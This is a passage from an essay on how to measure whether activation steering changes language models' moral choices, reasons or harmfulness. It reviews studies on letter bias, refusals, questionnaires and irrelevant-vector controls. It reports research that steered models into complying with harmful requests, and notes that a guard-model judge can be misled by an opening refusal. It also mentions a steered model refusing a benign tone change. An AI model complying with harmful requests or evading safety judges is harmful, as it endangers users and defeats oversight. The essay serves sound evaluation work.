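To avoid this, they can check each added sentence by asking whether a reader without it would know less or might reasonably act differently. The warning about alcohol passes this test, and an apology can too. For example, "I'm sorry, the dose I gave you earlier was wrong" corrects a dangerous error, and a program that deletes every sentence beginning with "I'm sorry" would delete that correction.

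Kind wording is harder to classify as style or substance, since it can be part of the help that someone in distress needs. Researchers who steer for compassion should decide before grading whether warmth counts as improvement. If they cannot agree, they can run the audit with and without counting it, and publish both results.

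## When is it enough to score only the verdict?

Scoring the verdict is enough when the claim is that steering changed what a model chooses, and the question has a few clear options. Apologies and moral remarks then don't raise the score, because no judge grades the prose. But the score can still mislead, since a model may pick an option because of its letter, or change its choice when researchers steer it with an unrelated concept. A verdict also doesn't show whether the model's reasons improved or whether the rest of its answer is safe.

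### One dilemma, two measures

The simplest way to record a verdict is a forced choice, in which the model picks option A or B and researchers count its answers. They can also measure the probability the model assigns to each letter before it writes one. Questionnaires work similarly but use a rating scale. If a model puts 10% of its probability on a rating of 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5, its expected rating is 4.2. Researchers can also let the model answer freely and extract the action from its answer, such as the amount of money it gives away in a game.

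In one dilemma from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the model can either kill the gang's leader, which is the only way to save them, or refuse. Sauter and Schirmer put each dilemma to a model 60 times, ten for each combination of three wordings and two option orders.

To get the probability directly, one compares the scores, called logits, that the model gives the two letters. Suppose that refusing has a logit of 5 and killing has a logit of 3. The probability of killing is then

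1 / (1 + e^(5 − 3)) = 0.12

If steering changes the logits to 4.5 and 3.5, the probability of choosing to kill rises to 0.27. In 60 sampled answers, we would expect about 7 choices to kill before steering and 16 after, though chance could easily move either count by three or more. A researcher who recorded only the most likely answer would find no change, because that answer would be to refuse both times.

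Now suppose the model also has a strong preference for the letter A, which adds 6 to the logit of whichever option comes first. Before steering, it chooses to kill 98% of the time when killing is option A and almost never when killing is option B. Averaged over the two orders, the probability of killing is 49.1% before steering and 49.7% after, so the rise from 12% to 27% shrinks to 0.6 points. The average also makes the model look undecided about the dilemma when it is mostly choosing a letter. If the preference for A is constant, averaging the difference in logits over the two orders, instead of the probabilities, removes the preference and recovers the original 12% and 27%.

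Refusals can also distort the score. When a model gives no valid answer to one wording of a dilemma, Sauter and Schirmer set its probability for that wording to 0.5. If a model chooses to kill 10% of the time, and a steering vector makes it decline to answer one of the three wordings, its average becomes (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3, or 23%. The model then seems more willing to kill, although it has only become more reluctant to answer. Most models in the study rarely declined, but a vector for harmlessness could easily have this effect. Reading only the probabilities of A and B hides refusals completely, because it ignores the probability that the model would write something else. Steering studies should therefore report refusals separately.

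### Why probabilities are not enough

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, made an early case for using probabilities to evaluate steering. In one example, they steered Llama 2 7B toward short-term thinking and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The model wrote that it would wait. But where the answer stated the choice, the words "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another run could just as easily have chosen the car now. Without steering, none of the ten likeliest words clearly favoured having the car now, so steering had caused a large change that the written answer didn't show.

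They also argued that researchers should test steering in the setting where they plan to use it. When they steered the same model to accept changes to its programming, it agreed, in a multiple-choice question, to use a more formal tone, but when asked the same thing without options, it replied that it could not change its tone without authorization. This is only one example, but it shows that success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text.

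They solved this by measuring how likely the model was to produce complete answers written in advance, some showing the behaviour and others its opposite. The vector for short-term thinking made far-sighted answers less likely, as intended, but it also made short-sighted answers slightly less likely. A forced choice would have shown the shift in preference towards short-sighted answers but not the drop in their likelihood.

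For ethics, this method can bring back style bias even without a judge, because the likelihood of a complete answer depends on all its words. If the honest answers contain more moral commentary than the dishonest ones, a vector that adds only moral vocabulary will make the honest answers more likely. The difference in likelihood would reflect the verdict only if the two sets matched in style, as in the example about Sam.

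### Steering moral choices

Sauter and Schirmer used forced choices to test whether steering could make Llama-3.1-8B more or less sensitive to the details of a dilemma. They added one of three kinds of detail to each dilemma: the benefits of breaking a moral rule, such as preventing a gang's further crimes; vivid suffering, such as hostages' screams; or a personal tie, such as making the hostages your family. The steering vector for each kind is a weighted average of the differences between the model's activations with and without the detail. Dilemmas got more weight if the detail had made the model more willing to break the rule, so the vector depended on the model's own choices rather than on a judge's taste.

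On 32 new dilemmas, each unit of steering strength raised the probability of breaking the rule by 2.2 percentage points with the benefits vector, 2.6 with the suffering vector and 1.7 with the personal-ties vector. Over the whole range tested, from −5 to 5, that is 17 to 26 points. A push toward one answer letter cannot explain this, because it would raise the probability with the options in one order and lower it with them in the other.

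This is good evidence that steering changed the model's choices, but not that it improved them, since the dilemmas have no agreed answer. In a survey of 132 people, the same kinds of detail also made respondents more willing to break the rules. It is also unclear whether the three vectors represent benefits, suffering and personal ties. The weighting favoured dilemmas where the model had moved toward breaking the rule, so each vector might contain a general push toward rule-breaking.

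To look for side effects, they ran the steered model on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions with known answers. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent when steered with the vector for suffering.

| Part of ETHICS | Strength −5 | No steering | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 58.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Utilitarianism | 68.9 | 70.1 | 61.2 |
| Virtue | 86.6 | 86.8 | 78.3 |
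| Deontology | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Justice | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Average | 62.8 | 65.5 | 62.2 |

Sauter and Schirmer say that steering improved the model's commonsense moral judgments. At a steering strength of 5, the gain was only 1.2 points, while accuracy on utilitarianism and virtue fell by more than 8 points each. Someone who ran only the commonsense test would have reported a moral improvement, even though the vector made the model worse overall.

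The scores for deontology and justice did not change at any of the eleven strengths, with any of the three vectors. The most likely explanation is that the model gave the same answer to every question, which would produce a constant score near 50%. If so, the flat scores do not show that steering left the model's grasp of duty and justice intact. Including them also makes the overall damage look smaller. At a strength of 5, accuracy fell by an average of 3.3 points across all five tests, but by 5.4 points across the three whose scores changed.

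### Moral questionnaires

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters while the models answered a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's moral concerns. They built vectors for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity by comparing descriptions of moral violations with descriptions of behaviour that breaks only a social convention. This comparison is better than one with neutral text because both sets describe someone doing something they shouldn't.

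In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the expected rating changed almost linearly with steering strength. This is partly because Yu and colleagues chose which layer to steer by how well the ratings responded there. But the result held in models from four families, and within the main range of strengths the models lost at most 2.25 points on a general knowledge test.

A model can easily agree that care is important, so a higher rating may be weak evidence of what it would choose. Yu and colleagues tested whether the effect extended beyond such ratings by steering models from authority toward care and giving them a questionnaire about personal values. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, though some of the six scores are summaries that include others. On a single question about political ideology, only 4 of the 14 models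 moved as predicted, and 4 others hardly moved. These checks are useful, but they still compare one questionnaire with another.

Questionnaire averages can look meaningful when the answers are not. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six models a questionnaire with two control questions to catch inattentive respondents. Three models failed the check, but their average scores were still close to those of 1,282 Norwegians because they gave much the same answer to every question. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had a 99% chance of passing, but only 30% when the researchers reversed the scale so that 1 was the highest rating. It seems to have responded to the position of the digits rather than their meaning.

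Andersen and Dichas also steered Gemma 4 with a loyalty vector. On a scale from 6 to 36, this raised the model's loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Steering toward betrayal instead brought the model's profile closer to the Norwegian average than it had been without steering, mainly by reducing its unusually high scores for care and fairness. If moral improvement were defined as similarity to people, steering toward betrayal would therefore count as an improvement. Andersen and Dichas built each vector from a single pair of sentences, which may be why the steering was so poorly targeted.

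A model's answers to a questionnaire may also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) makes this argument about political tests, and moral questionnaires could have the same weakness.

### Is a changed verdict a changed moral judgment?

Scoring only the verdict is not necessarily enough. *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection*, presented at ICML in 2026, steered a model as it made decisions in invented policy scenarios. Some steering vectors represented concepts ethically relevant to policymaking, and others represented irrelevant themes. The irrelevant vectors flipped decisions at least as often as the relevant ones. The scenario's framing of the policy made more difference than the kind of concept.

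If a vector for an unrelated topic can change a model's decision, then a change under an ethics vector doesn't show that the model weighed the ethics differently. The steering may only have disturbed a decision that was close to the boundary. Xu and Sun found a similar problem with rival ethical theories, but this one is more basic because even a vector with no ethical content can change the result.

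However, the share of decisions that flip does not indicate which way they flip. Suppose an ethics vector changes 20 decisions out of 100, all toward the more ethical option, while an irrelevant vector changes 10 toward it and 10 away from it. Both flip 20 decisions, but only the ethics vector makes the model's choices more ethical on balance. The two kinds of vector in the policy audit could have differed in this way even though they flipped decisions about equally often.

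A steering study can deal with both points by building several vectors for irrelevant topics, using the same method and size, and comparing the net changes. If an ethics vector raises the share of ethical choices from 60% to 75%, and the irrelevant vectors raise it to 68% on average, only 7 of the 15 points are specific to the ethics vector. Using several irrelevant vectors also shows how much the effect varies between arbitrary topics. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge a related gap in their work, which did not test how models respond to morally irrelevant changes to a dilemma.

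The opposite problem is a verdict that hardly ever changes. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues used a questionnaire that helps German voters compare parties. Qwen-2.5-7B gave locked answers on 89% of the items and Gemma-2-9B on 95%. If 89 of 100 answers are fixed, a vector that reverses half of the others changes only five or six. Probabilities may show a shift even when the answer stays the same, but a change from 99.9% to 98% matters little in practice if the model still almost always gives that answer. Researchers should therefore check before steering how many items have answers that can change, and report results for those items separately.

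Even when a vector changes moral answers, the effect may be narrow. Hollbeck and colleagues built a vector from the contrast between duty-based and consequence-based reasoning. On Mistral-7B, it shifted answers to a moral test in the expected direction but changed neither of two political measures. On Gemma-2-9B, it didn't even shift answers to the moral test.

Looking inside the vector doesn't settle the question either. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with features that a separate network had learned to pick out in Gemma-2-2B. The vectors contained the features for their own concept at most 0.4% of the time. Most of the concepts were not moral, and the learned features may be an imperfect guide to how the model represents a concept. Still, the result is another reason not to assume that a vector changes behaviour through the concept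 it is named after.

### When the reasons and the choice disagree

A model's choice can also be a poor guide to its reasons. In *REASONING OR RHETORIC?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses to six well-known dilemmas from 13 unsteered models. A judge assigned each response to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

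The judge placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, where only about 20% of adults fall. Overall, the stage of a model's reasons was fairly closely associated with the action it chose (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often appealed to universal principles while choosing actions that the researchers considered more typical of the middle stages. Large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1, had the smallest gaps between their reasons and their actions.

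Kasat and colleagues call this a logical inconsistency, which may be too strong. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, and people at the same stage can choose differently. In one of the dilemmas, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife's life. Someone could defend stealing it by appealing to the value of life, or oppose it by appealing to a universal duty not to steal. So a mismatch between the argument's stage and the stage assigned to the choice does not prove that the two conflict.

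The high stages may also partly reflect style. A judge could assign a response to the top stage because it mentions human dignity, even if its argument doesn't depend on it. Kasat and colleagues compared three judges, but the comparison would not reveal a weakness that all three share. The study still supports recording reasons and choices separately, because a steering vector could change one without changing the other.

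### Harm that the verdict leaves out

Someone might ask whether to poison a neighbour's barking dog. One answer says no and suggests talking to the neighbour. Another says no, then explains which poison would work and how to avoid suspicion. Both give the right verdict, so a measure that records only the verdict scores them the same.

Many requests have no verdict to score. If a user asks for a message that will make a former partner feel guilty, the model could refuse, write something honest about being hurt, or write something manipulative. Many other answers fall between these, and how harmful each one is depends on its details. Researchers could ask the model whether it would help with such a request, but its answer might not match what it writes when given the request. The model that agreed to change its tone only when given options to pick from showed a similar mismatch.

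*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that steering can make a model produce more harmful text while barely changing its moral verdicts. The researchers steered three small models to comply with harmful requests and looked for side effects on other tests. One test had 750 questions about commonsense morality, scored by whether the model chose the correct answer. Moral accuracy fell severely in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in Qwen-2.5-7B, although the most effective steering methods increased harmful compliance in both. Someone who checked only the moral questions would have concluded that steering had left Qwen about as safe as before.

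Siu and colleagues had to grade text to measure harmful compliance, and they used the guard model Llama Guard 4. This reintroduces the risk of style bias, because an opening refusal sometimes misled this judge in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The models also wrote at most 64 tokens per answer, so an answer that would have refused first and given harmful details later might have looked safe. Neither problem is likely to explain the difference between the two models' moral scores, because those scores did not depend on the guard model. Some form of text grading is hard to avoid when measuring harmlessness, so it is sensible to audit the judge and read complete answers.

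The measure a study needs therefore depends on what it claims steering has done:

| Claim about steering | Measure it needs | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes different choices | Forced choices or answer probabilities, with the options in both orders | Compare with vectors for irrelevant topics, and report refusals and locked answers |
| The model gives different reasons | Grades for the reasons, comparing answers with the same verdict | Test the judge for style sensitivity, and compare with a vector for a rival moral view |
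| The model writes less harmful text | Safety labels for complete answers to open-ended requests | Test the judge with the wording that steering adds, and have people check a sample |
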